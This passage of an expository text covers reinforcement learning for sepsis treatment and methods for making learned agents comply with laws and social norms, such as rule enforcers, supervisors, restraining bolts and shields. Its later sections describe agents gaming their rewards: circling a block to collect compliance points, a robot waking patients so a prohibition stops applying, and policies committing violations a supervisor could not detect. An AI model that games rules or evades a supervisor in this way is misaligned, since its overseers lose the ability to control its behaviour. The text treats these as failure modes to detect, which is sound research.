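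They also saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried, looked better. In another test, the policy controlled only when to put patients on a ventilator, and it did so noticeably more often than doctors. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options. With only ventilation available, the policy had used it for patients it identified as needing help of some kind, which is a medical case of decision dominance.

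Confounding also weakens the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the AI Clinician's advice. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own policy, and deaths were lowest where the gap was zero. They repeated this for a policy that chose at random and one that never treated anyone. All three curves had the same shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses were small, so a large gap usually meant that the patient had received a large dose, which doctors give to the sickest patients.

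Three of the AI Clinician's five authors also co-authored this critique. In a later response to other critics, they and their colleagues acknowledged another weakness in their plot. It averaged the dose gap over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and then a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

### The dispute over the learned strategy

Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that in most of the 500 versions in the 2018 paper, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the evaluation of that policy used only the healthiest patients, those who had received no drugs. They argued that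 the AI Clinician couldn't have benefited in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

The explanation is correct, but it confirms that the method can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care. It also doesn't show that the patients who contributed most to the AI Clinician's score were typical. To settle that, the developers would have to report how ill those patients were and how much each one contributed.

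Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the system using 5,366 patients and one-hour steps. They described a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model and that the example was a single selected patient, whose own doctors had also done little. One case shows that such a policy can miss an emergency, but researchers would need to count such failures across many patients to find out whether it does so more often than doctors.

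The length of the time steps is a more general concern. Within one four-hour step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary of that step may show normal pressure and a vasopressor dose, so a system trained on it could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data.

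The two sides disagreed most about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure, because survival after 90 days is weak evidence of whether any particular dose worked. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets, and that treatments can improve short-term measurements while making survival less likely. Their caution is reasonable because blood pressure is a proxy, but the reward could penalize a few clear dangers without making blood pressure the main goal.

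Komorowski and colleagues also defended their model of how patients change over time. When they simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, the death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This shows that the model reproduces ordinary care on average, but it doesn't test what would happen under different doses. On rare treatments, they reported that doctors had used the recommended option more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, the recommendation was a treatment that doctors had used at most 5% of the time.

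They described the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients directly. As a proof of concept, it showed that a policy can be learned from hospital records, but the evidence could not establish that following that policy would save lives.

### Testing the recommendations for obvious dangers

Members of the same team later counted unsafe recommendations. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four dangerous decisions, using expert opinion and published research:

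- little or no fluid and no vasopressor for a patient with very low blood pressure
- the maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure
- no fluid for a patient with low pressure in both the arteries and the large veins near the heart
- the maximum fluid dose for a patient with normal blood pressure who has already accumulated too much fluid

Doctors had made one of these choices at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records, and the AI Clinician chose one at 20,079. It did better than the doctors on all four dangers except the third listed, where the difference was not significant. These results are better evidence on untreated low blood pressure than Jeter and colleagues' single patient, because they come from many patients and the original system.

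The researchers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe choice, which they set by trial and error. The number of unsafe choices fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total. The policy still made unsafe choices because the penalty lowered their score but didn't prohibit them.

Some of the doctors' apparent mistakes may have been sensible. A patient with a brain injury can need high blood pressure, for example, and doctors may tolerate low pressure in someone who is otherwise fairly well. The test therefore can't show that the policy is safer than doctors overall. It also checks each recommendation in a situation that arose under the doctors' care, so it can't reveal dangers that would develop after the policy had made several decisions itself.

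The estimated values are another reason for caution. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. If these are on the original scale, the doctors' score would mean that about half the patients died, but fewer than a fifth had died within 90 days in the 2018 data. The original policy's score would mean that almost no patients died.

### Vasopressin in septic shock

A more recent study, known as OVISS, addressed a narrower question. Patients with septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low, usually receive a vasopressor called norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add a second one, vasopressin, but there is little agreement on when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (*JAMA*, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin.

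The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and evaluated it on other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The policy is easier to evaluate because it decides only when to start vasopressin. A patient starts the drug only once, so over 120 hours there are at most 121 possible sequences (starting in any one of the hours, or never). The AI Clinician's 25 options at each step produce 625 sequences after two steps.

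The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and blood lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen. It included the short-term measures that Jeter and colleagues wanted, but a policy could improve those measures without saving lives. The discount factor was 0.99 per hour, so a death after 120 hours counted for 30% of its undiscounted weight. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99 per four hours, the same death would count for 74%. Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated their analysis with lower discount factors and with equal weights for the parts of the reward.

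The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients from the other hospitals, while doctors did so in 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, at a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 for doctors. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients whose care did not match the policy died, this would mean about 35% of those with matching care died.

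These are real deaths, but nobody assigned patients to follow the policy. Doctors may have started vasopressin late because a patient was deteriorating. Rimawi (2025, *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*) describes evidence that patients who started the drug at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels died more often, and attributes this to how ill they were, not to the exact timing.

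Kalimouttou and colleagues tested for such confounding in several ways. For example, they looked for effects that should not exist, such as a link between following the policy and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered block of time. They also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result. Applying the standard approximation for common outcomes to the odds ratio of 0.81 gives an E-value of about 1.5. An unrecorded factor associated with both survival and care that matched the policy by a ratio of 1.5 each, beyond everything the study adjusted for, could account for the whole difference. A doctor's judgement of how ill a patient looks could plausibly be such a factor.

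Randomised trials of vasopressin give less reason to expect a large benefit. *ABC'S of AI* cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04, and advises caution because the OVISS result is better than that. The trials and OVISS could both be right, since the trials tested whether to give the drug and OVISS concerned when to start it. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes a trial of 778 patients that found no overall benefit. Among the less severely ill patients, 35.8% of those who received vasopressin died within 90 days, compared with 46.1% of those who did not. This supports the idea of starting early, but subgroup results from a trial with no overall effect are often due to chance.

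A randomised trial called VASSPR tests when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between two strategies. One recommends starting vasopressin when a patient is on a low dose of other vasopressors, and the other recommends starting it when that dose is four times as high. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Doctors may depart from the strategy.

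VASSPR can show whether starting earlier saves lives, but it compares two fixed thresholds and doesn't test the learned policy. If the lower threshold turns out better, a hospital could adopt it without using reinforcement learning. Showing that the policy improves on a simple threshold would require a trial comparing the two. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah also says that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes most of the evidence on using AI to tailor fluid treatment for sepsis as retrospective and suitable mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

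### Whether the advice is equally good for everyone

The main results for both the AI Clinician and OVISS are averages over all patients, but Kalimouttou and colleagues also evaluated their policy separately by sex, by age above and below 65, and by race. One of their three racial categories, "other/unknown", includes Asian, Hispanic and Native American patients, so the category's average could hide a harm to one of these groups.

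The training patients also differed from those in the evaluation. About 46% were white and 45% were in the "other/unknown" category, compared with 73% and 16% at the outside hospitals. A good overall result at those hospitals therefore mostly reflects performance on white patients.

Differences are hard to detect in small groups. The outside hospitals had 1,064 Black patients. Suppose half received care that matched the policy, and about 40% died. The difference in death rates between the two halves would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the five-point benefit estimated above would be indistinguishable from no benefit. Off-policy evaluation makes this worse by discarding records. If only 25 patients match a policy throughout, a group that makes up a tenth of the population contributes two or three of them.

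Confounding can also differ between groups. If doctors tend to treat one group later, its patients will be sicker on average when they receive a drug, and the drug will look less effective for them. A policy trained on those records could then learn to withhold the drug from that group, even if the reward is the same for every survivor. Applying one of the fairness criteria described earlier to the estimated outcomes would not correct this, because the estimates would be wrong.

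### Checks before the policy advises a clinician

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) suggests asking whether the system has all the information that influences doctors' decisions, how much of the data supports the evaluation, and whether the policy will behave as intended with new patients. The checks below describe evidence that a hospital can request to help answer these questions.

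1. Doctors and nurses list what they consider when choosing the treatment, and the developers show where each item appears in the data. They also confirm that the policy uses only information available at the time. The AI Clinician's data included some laboratory results before doctors could have seen them.
2. The developers retrain the policy with different random starting points and groupings of patients. Where the versions disagree about a patient, the system should give no advice.
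3. They report how many patients carry most of the weight in the evaluation, how ill those patients were and how long they stayed. They do this for each group of patients as well as overall.
4. They score a random policy and a policy of never treating with the same method. If either scores higher than the doctors, a high score for the learned policy is not evidence that it is good.
5. They convert the estimated value into a death rate, so that clinicians can judge whether it is believable.
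6. Clinicians write a list of dangerous decisions before seeing the results, and the developers count how often the policy makes each one. Clinicians then review the cases where the policy differs most from ordinary care.
7. The hospital runs the policy on its own recent records, then on live data without showing anyone the advice. This can reveal missing data and changes in practice, but not whether the advice helps patients.
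8. The developers test how doctors respond to the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios with the AI Clinician, including some where its doses were close to what doctors had given and some where only one of the two was.
9. A randomised trial compares patients whose doctors receive the advice with patients whose doctors do not, under an agreed rule for stopping early if the advice causes harm.

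The trial would need about 2,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 40% to 35%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 40% to 38%, which is closer to what the earlier vasopressin trials suggest, would take about 18,600. A hospital that cannot take part in a trial of that size can still use the learned policy to suggest simple treatment rules worth testing. Even if a trial succeeds, monitoring after release is still necessary.

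## Checking behaviour against laws and social norms

A hospital can judge a dosing policy by how many patients survive, but results are a weaker guide to whether a policy obeys rules, because a driver can break the law without hurting anyone. Checking compliance requires a list of the norms that apply and a way to tell, at each moment, whether the policy is following them.

Norms include obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and they often depend on definitions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a law that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits a right turn if it is safe. People understand this at once, but a machine also needs definitions specifying that turning right counts as proceeding and what counts as unsafe, such as moving within a metre of another object.

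### Why norms are hard to write as one reward

A fixed penalty for crossing a solid white line can't separate legal crossings from illegal ones, because the law depends on whether the vehicle ahead is stationary and the reward depends on the delay. Britain's Highway Code lets a driver cross the line, if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle but not a slow car. Suppose a reward function subtracts 20 points for crossing and 1 point for each second of delay. The car will legally pass a stationary van that would delay it for a minute, but it will also illegally overtake a slow car that would delay it for 30 seconds. Raising the penalty to 40 points prevents that overtaking, but the car then waits behind a van that is unloading for 35 seconds, and it still illegally overtakes a slow car to avoid a 45-second delay.

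Designers can write this exception into the formula, but norms can also conflict. In Neufeld's example, a parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed, although the law forbids it. In other cases, every available action breaks a norm, so the system has to choose the least bad one.

Some duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only after another duty has been broken. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) describes a rule that a car must keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front of and behind it. If the vehicle behind gets closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more space in front. A reward that only penalises short gaps could instead teach the car to speed up, which restores the gap behind but shortens the one in front.

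Deadlines add another difficulty. A robot that must return a key before the end of a shift can break this rule only if it took the key earlier. The policy's state has to include whether it did, or training can't connect the penalty with its cause.

### Eliciting and enforcing SLEEC rules

SLEEC rules are a way to write norms in a form that engineers can use. The name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Townsend and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and it proceeds in steps:

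1. List the principles that matter in the setting, such as privacy, autonomy and avoiding harm.
2. Go through what the system can do and find where each ability affects a principle.
3. Write a default rule for each of these points, in the form "if this happens, do that".
4. Show the rules to lawyers, ethicists, users and others with a stake in the system, and ask when each rule would be wrong. Add their answers as "unless" clauses.
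5. Look for rules that demand incompatible actions, and repeat the process until nobody raises a new concern.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a robot that helps patients with diabetes exercise and follow a diet in a rehabilitation centre. One of its nine rules covers a patient who stops exercising. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, but if the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen what they want to do. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

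A separate program, the enforcer, monitors the conditions, works out which action the rules require, and sends it to the robot, overriding other plans. If C₀ is the condition that triggers the rule and C₁, C₂ and so on are its "unless" conditions, the enforcer requires action Oᵢ when

$$C_0\land C_1\land\dots\land C_i\land\neg C_{i+1}$$

It goes down the list and stops before the first condition that is false, so the order matters a great deal. If a patient finishes every repetition and then feels chest pain, the first "unless" condition is false, and under the rule the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. An assessor should confirm that the main program handles them.

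The mealtime rule has a similar gap. Its last clause alerts a nurse if the patient is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but that clause follows others about the patient being asleep and in REM sleep. If an awake patient is at the same risk, the rule, read literally, only reminds them to eat.

De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, and the enforcer selected the expected action every time. The expected answers came from the same rules, so the tests show only that the software applies the rules as written. Evidence on whether the rules are right comes from interviews with four academics in computing fields who had published on SLEEC rules. Their feedback improved several of the rules, but a nurse or a patient might have noticed different problems.

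The enforcer added an average of 76 milliseconds, which is negligible for a care robot, but a car at 50 km/h would travel about a metre in that time. The tests supplied the conditions directly, so they don't cover errors in perception. The team demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, and the prototype did not yet support time limits such as the one-minute rest.

### A supervisor that reasons about rules

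An enforcer can correct a policy without changing what it has learned. The normative supervisor, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2021, can also operate during training. At each step, it translates the situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, a formal language in which one rule can override another. A theorem prover then works out which actions the norms forbid.

In its original role, the supervisor removes the forbidden actions and lets the policy choose among the rest. If every action breaks a norm, it keeps those that break the fewest (Neufeld, 2023, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*). This guarantees that the policy chooses a compliant action whenever one is available, provided that the description of the situation is correct. But the supervisor doesn't plan ahead. If a road leads to private property that a car may not enter, the supervisor blocks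 the car only at the boundary.

Neufeld's 2022 method makes avoiding violations a separate training objective. A supervisor checks each action for violations, and the system learns two values for the action: its expected task reward and its expected penalties for violations. The system then finds the actions with the lowest expected penalties and picks the one with the highest expected task reward. Alternatively, it can add the two values, giving enough weight to the penalties.

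Neufeld tested both versions on a tiny game of Pac-Man with one ghost, where the norms forbid eating the ghost even though doing so earns 200 points. The two versions learned the same policy. The table shows averages over 1,000 games.

| Method | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.5% | 442 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary training, then supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
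| Violations as a separate objective | 82.0% | 434 | 0.14 |
| Separate objective, then supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Adding the supervisor to an ordinary policy prevented violations but ruined its play, because the policy had learned to rely on an action the supervisor blocked. A policy trained with the norms and then supervised won the most games and almost eliminated violations. This is a good reason to do both, although the evidence comes from a grid of 15 squares.

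If some policy minimises violations from every starting point, the best policy under the separate-objective method is mathematically guaranteed to do so too. Training doesn't always find the best policy, which may be why Pac-Man still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. The method also gives every violation the same penalty, so a car that has already broken the 10-metre rule may be penalised equally for slowing down and for carrying on.

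### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, attaches a separate reward to each rule. A small program called an automaton tracks what has happened so far under each rule, for example that a robot has taken a key and not yet returned it. The automaton's current position is part of the policy's input, so training can handle rules with deadlines.

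The original version rewarded compliance, which can teach a policy to waste time. Suppose a car earns 1 point a second for obeying the rule "if someone is waiting at the crossing, stop", and 50 points for reaching its destination. The car logically obeys the rule whenever nobody is waiting, so it would earn 600 points by circling an empty block for ten minutes, but only 110 by arriving after one minute.

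Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, removed this incentive by penalising violations instead. If R is the task reward and rᵢ is the penalty for breaking norm i, the reward for a step becomes

$$R'=R-\sum_i r_i\,v_i$$

where vᵢ is 1 if the step breaks norm i and 0 otherwise. Contrary-to-duty obligations fit easily into this formula. A car that is too close to the vehicle behind pays one penalty if it slows down and two if it doesn't, so it still has a reason to slow down.

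This version offers no guarantee about how often the policy will break a norm, because designers choose the penalties by trial and error. Knox and colleagues criticised this practice when it was used to design rewards for driving.

### Following one conflict through the ordered method

In the method described by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, designers rank the norms and an algorithm calculates the penalties that enforce the ranking, so nobody has to guess them. They demonstrated it with a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant must reach the market before sundown and avoid dangerous areas, but every route to the market passes through at least one. The designers ranked the deadline above avoiding danger.

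The algorithm first finds all the policies that would be best under some set of penalties. From these, it selects the ones with the fewest expected violations of the deadline, and then, among those, the one with the fewest expected violations of the danger rule. This rules out staying at home, which breaks the deadline, and a route through two dangerous areas, because a route through one is enough. Finally, the algorithm calculates the smallest penalties that make the selected policy earn the most reward.

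The resulting penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The lower-ranked norm has the larger penalty because the task reward also affects what the merchant does. If we ignore discounting and apply one penalty per dangerous area, going to market through one area is better than staying at home when trading earns over 42 points more (57.5 − 15.5). The merchant already has a reason to go to market, so the deadline penalty only has to cover the part of the danger penalty that the trading reward doesn't. The danger penalty has to outweigh the extra resources beyond the second area. A buyer therefore can't infer a system's priorities from the size of its penalties.

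After training with these penalties, the merchant went through one dangerous area, reached the market in time and avoided the second area, even though the route through it offered more resources. When only the danger rule applied, the merchant circled near its home until the run ended.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under the calculated penalties respects the ranking. But the proof counts discounted violations, so it has the same problem with delayed harm. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count as about 0.7 of an immediate violation. A policy could therefore satisfy the guarantee by postponing violations, even if it commits more of them.

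The calculation is also slow and memory-intensive, taking about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory for two norms on a small map. Designers may need to repeat it if the map or the task reward changes. Suspending a norm takes less computation, because the system learns a separate value for each norm and can set the suspended norm's weight to zero.

### Why a strict ranking can leave a car in the garage

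In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) adapted restraining bolts to neural networks, which can handle larger problems. They tested the method on a bigger game of Pac-Man with two ghosts. A rule against eating ghosts cut violations from about 3.7 per game to less than 0.01. The score fell from about 1,490 to between 840 and 870, mostly because Pac-Man no longer earned points for eating ghosts.

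They then added a higher-ranked duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, so the right behaviour was to eat exactly one. The policy trained with the PPO learning algorithm failed in this duty in about 4% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts. The policy trained with another algorithm, DQN, failed in 41% of games and won only 18%. The same norms can therefore produce very different behaviour depending on the algorithm, so an assessor has to test the trained policy itself.

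In the 2026 method, Neufeld and colleagues try out many sets of penalties and score the resulting policies. They multiply the weight by a number b for each step up the ranking, and mostly used b = 10. They don't enforce a strict ranking because any trip carries some risk, so if avoiding collisions always came first, the best policy for a car would be to stay in the garage.

This gives the car a reason to drive, but the result depends on b. Suppose b is 10, and a car's score is the share of its task that it completes, plus 10 times the share of passengers it collects on time, plus 100 times the share of trips without a collision. A parked car scores 100. A car that completes 90% of its task and collects 99% of its passengers on time scores 0.9 + 9.9 + 100(1 − p), where p is the chance of a collision per trip. Driving scores higher unless the car crashes on more than 10.8% of its trips. Lowering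 that threshold to one in a million trips would require a b of about a million. Relaxing the ranking therefore requires the same risk calculation as an ordinary reward function.

### Norm avoidance

A policy may also learn to prevent a norm from applying. Suppose a hospital robot is forbidden to take a shortcut through a ward while the patients are asleep. If it rattles its trolley at the door and wakes them, the norm no longer applies and it can take the shortcut. The robot has broken no rule on its list, so a penalty for violations does not discourage this behaviour.

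In the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking. Alcaraz proposes a system in which advisers representing different stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies. Such a system depends on exceptions, which the policy can exploit.

Avoiding a norm is sometimes acceptable. For example, a car that takes a different road to stay out of a school zone is doing what the zone's speed limit is meant to encourage. Alcaraz's tests vary three circumstances that affect whether avoidance is wrong: whether the agent or something else cancels the norm, whether a fully compliant route exists, and whether the agent has another goal that would cancel the norm anyway. For instance, if a nurse has asked the robot to wake a patient for medicine, using the shortcut afterwards is harmless.

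To check whether a policy avoids situations where a norm applies, an assessor can count how often those situations arise, as well as how often the policy breaks the norm. If patients were asleep on 60% of the robot's night visits before training and 20% afterwards, the assessor should find out why. Neufeld's 2023 dissertation reports that when the supervisor blocked violations during training, some policies learned to commit violations that it didn't detect.

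### Robots moving among people

A robot in a corridor has to follow social norms that nobody has written down precisely. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Edward Hall described a personal zone that extends about 1.2 metres from the body, and robot designers often use his figures. This distance fails as a fixed rule in narrow corridors. If a robot and a person are each half a metre wide, they need a corridor 2.2 metres wide to pass 1.2 metres apart. In a two-metre corridor, the robot would have to stop or back away, although most people would accept a closer pass there.

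Preferred distance also depends on the person. In a 2009 experiment with 30 people, Takayama and Pantofaru found that those with experience of pets or robots let a robot come closer. Frail or anxious patients may not tolerate a hospital robot at the distance that engineers accepted in a laboratory.

Reinforcement learning can teach robots some social conventions. In 2017, Chen, Everett and colleagues trained a robot in simulation, penalising it for breaking conventions about which side to pass on. The robot then travelled at walking speed among pedestrians in a real building. By changing the penalty, designers could train it to keep to the left or the right.

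Crowds are harder because a cautious robot may freeze. Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of stepping into its path. If the robot treats their movements as independent, it calculates only a 35% chance that the path will stay clear, so a robot with a 5% risk limit doesn't move. In practice, people make room for each other, and a planner that doesn't account for this will stop when a person would walk on.

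In 2015, Trautman, Ma and colleagues reported tests of robot navigation in 488 runs through real crowds. Their planner, which predicted how people and the robot would adjust to each other, performed about as well as a human operator in crowds of nearly 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. None of these planners used reinforcement learning, but the results are a strong argument for training among simulated people who react to the robot.

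However, if those simulated people always step aside and the reward counts only speed and collisions, the robot can learn not to give way. A test should therefore record how often people had to stop or change course for the robot, with separate results for people who use wheelchairs, walking frames or white canes.

### Delivery robots and disabled pedestrians

In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a busy street when she found a Starship delivery robot standing on the kerb ramp she needed. She wrote that she was stuck in the road as the traffic light changed. The university paused its trial of the robots. In September 2025, a widely shared video from West Hollywood showed a Serve Robotics robot stop in front of a man on a mobility scooter, and the two collided.

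There is no public evidence that reinforcement learning caused either incident, but both show what a test of a learned policy could miss. Waiting at the kerb is normally careful behaviour, and the Pittsburgh robot didn't hit anyone. A pedestrian who can step over the kerb would hardly have noticed the robot. The missing norms were to keep the ramp clear and, if already blocking it, to move as soon as someone needs it. The second is another contrary-to-duty obligation. Designers are more likely to learn of such norms if they involve wheelchair users in writing the rules.

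### Whose norms count

Laws differ between places. Most of the United States allows a right turn on red after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it. A car that crosses the city boundary therefore needs its location in its state representation and a rule set that changes with location. The ordered restraining bolt and the SLEEC enforcer both let the rule set change without retraining the whole policy.

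Social norms have no officially defined limits. A 2017 survey of almost 9,000 people in 42 countries by Sorokowska and colleagues found that the average preferred distance from a stranger ranged from less than 80 centimetres in Argentina to more than 1.3 metres in Romania. A robot that uses a national average will still stand too close to some people. If the robot can't tell what someone prefers, a larger distance is usually the safer default, unless the robot would then block the way.

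A system that learns norms from local behaviour also learns bad habits, such as failing to give way at crossings. Local law should set the minimum standard, and the people the system affects should have a say in the rest. When those people disagree, the developer should record whose view it followed and why, because rules that most residents like can still exclude a few of them from the pavement.

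### When breaking a rule is right

Countries also differ on when a driver may break a rule. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to let emergency vehicles pass while complying with all traffic signs, so edging past the light could be a violation. German law requires drivers to clear the way immediately, and courts there have generally accepted that this can include edging cautiously past a red light.

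The argument for letting a system break rules is that no list of exceptions will ever be complete. It would be unacceptable, for example, for a car to hit a child in order to obey a law against crossing a solid line. The argument against is that a human driver who speeds to a hospital makes one decision and can be asked to justify it, whereas a policy that overestimates emergencies would make every car that runs it speed.

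How the conflict arose also matters. Neufeld suggests that there is no reason to penalise a driver for a conflict outside their control, but there may be if the driver's own choices caused it. If a delivery robot accepts more orders than it can deliver on time at a legal speed, the resulting conflict between punctuality and the speed limit doesn't justify speeding. A penalty for causing such conflicts encourages the policy to plan ahead.

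Developers can write an explicit permission for each foreseeable case in which breaking a rule is justified, instead of leaving the trade-off to the policy, and have a lawyer approve it. For example, a car could be permitted to cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone when the other lane is clear. The car should log every use of the permission so that reviewers can check whether the emergency was real and how often the permission is used. Frequent use of a permission meant for rare cases may be a sign of norm avoidance.

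## Choosing safeguards: constraints, action filters and human judgement

A rule or permission changes what a car does only if part of the system enforces it. Builders can limit violations during training, block forbidden actions when the policy proposes them, or use human judgement to shape what the policy learns.

| Safeguard | What it needs | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
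| Constrained training | A measurable cost and a limit on it | At best, an average cost within the limit under training conditions | The harm falls on a few people, or conditions change |
| Shield | A model of the environment and a precise rule | No violations if the model is right and the start is safe | The model is wrong, observations are late, or no safe action remains |
| Human judgement | Records of behaviour, or raters who compare outcomes | Nothing | The policy learns bad habits, or the views of a few raters |

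### Constrained training

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the harm that designers want to limit separate from the reward. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π, C(π) its expected cost, such as the share of crossings where the car fails to give way, and d the limit. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d$$

A common algorithm puts a price on violations, called a multiplier and written λ. Training maximises J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), and after each round the algorithm adjusts the price:

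$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is 1%, the car fails to give way at 3% of crossings, the penalty λ is 20 points per violation and η is 100. The new penalty is 20 + 100 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 22 points per violation. The penalty keeps rising while violations exceed 1% and falls when they drop below it.

Designers therefore choose a maximum violation rate, which a regulator can understand, instead of guessing a penalty. If the multiplier never stops rising, the algorithm has probably found no policy that meets the limit.

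A limit on an average still allows violations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) note that violations are especially likely early in training and when conditions differ from those in training. The limit also acts as an allowance, because the objective doesn't reward reducing violations below the 1% limit.

A limit on the average failure rate, like an average reward, can hide unequal harm. Suppose a self-driving car may fail to give way to pedestrians at most 1% of the time on average. A car that always gives way to nine-tenths of pedestrians but fails to give way to the rest 10% of the time meets this limit (0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 1%), as does a car that fails to give way to each pedestrian 1% of the time. If the pedestrians in the first car's neglected tenth walk slowly, waiting for them takes longest, so that car can earn a higher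 return than the second, and training will then select it.

Per-group limits prevent this by requiring C_g(π) ≤ d for every group g, with a separate multiplier for each. In the example, the slow walkers' rate is nine percentage points over the limit, so with η = 100 their multiplier rises by 9 in one round.

Small groups make these updates erratic. If a round has 1,000 runs and a group appears in 1% of them, the update for that group relies on ten runs. Even if the car violates the constraint for that group 5% of the time, the ten runs have a 60% chance of containing no violation. The multiplier then falls when it should rise. Designers can avoid this by simulating the group more often than it appears on the road and calculating its violation rate separately.

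Per-group limits protect only the groups that someone thought to list. A worst-case limit instead caps the average violation rate among the people or situations with the highest rates, such as the worst tenth. In the example, that average is 10%, so the car exceeds the limit.

The worst tenth has to be a tenth of people or situations, not of runs. If 1% of all runs contain a violation, the worst tenth of runs has a 10% violation rate whether the violations always affect the same people or the risk is shared by everyone. Developers can tell these cases apart by simulating the same situation with the same pedestrian many times.

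### How to build a shield

Some violations are serious enough that designers want to rule them out one action at a time. A shield does this with a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. Cano Córdoba describes the standard construction as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. For a car approaching a crossing, a simplified version has four steps:

1. Model the car. Each second it brakes by 5 metres per second, holds its speed or accelerates by 5, then travels for one second at the new speed.
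2. State the rule. The car must not enter the crossing while a person is on it, and in the worst case the person stays there.
3. Mark every state that breaks the rule. Then mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat until there is nothing new to mark.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another unmarked state.

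Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 30 metres from the crossing. Accelerating would leave it 10 metres away at 20 metres per second. It would then need 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 metres to stop, so the shield blocks that action. Holding its speed would leave it 15 metres away, and it would need 10 + 5 = 15 metres to stop. The shield therefore allows it to hold its speed, but a second later will allow only braking.

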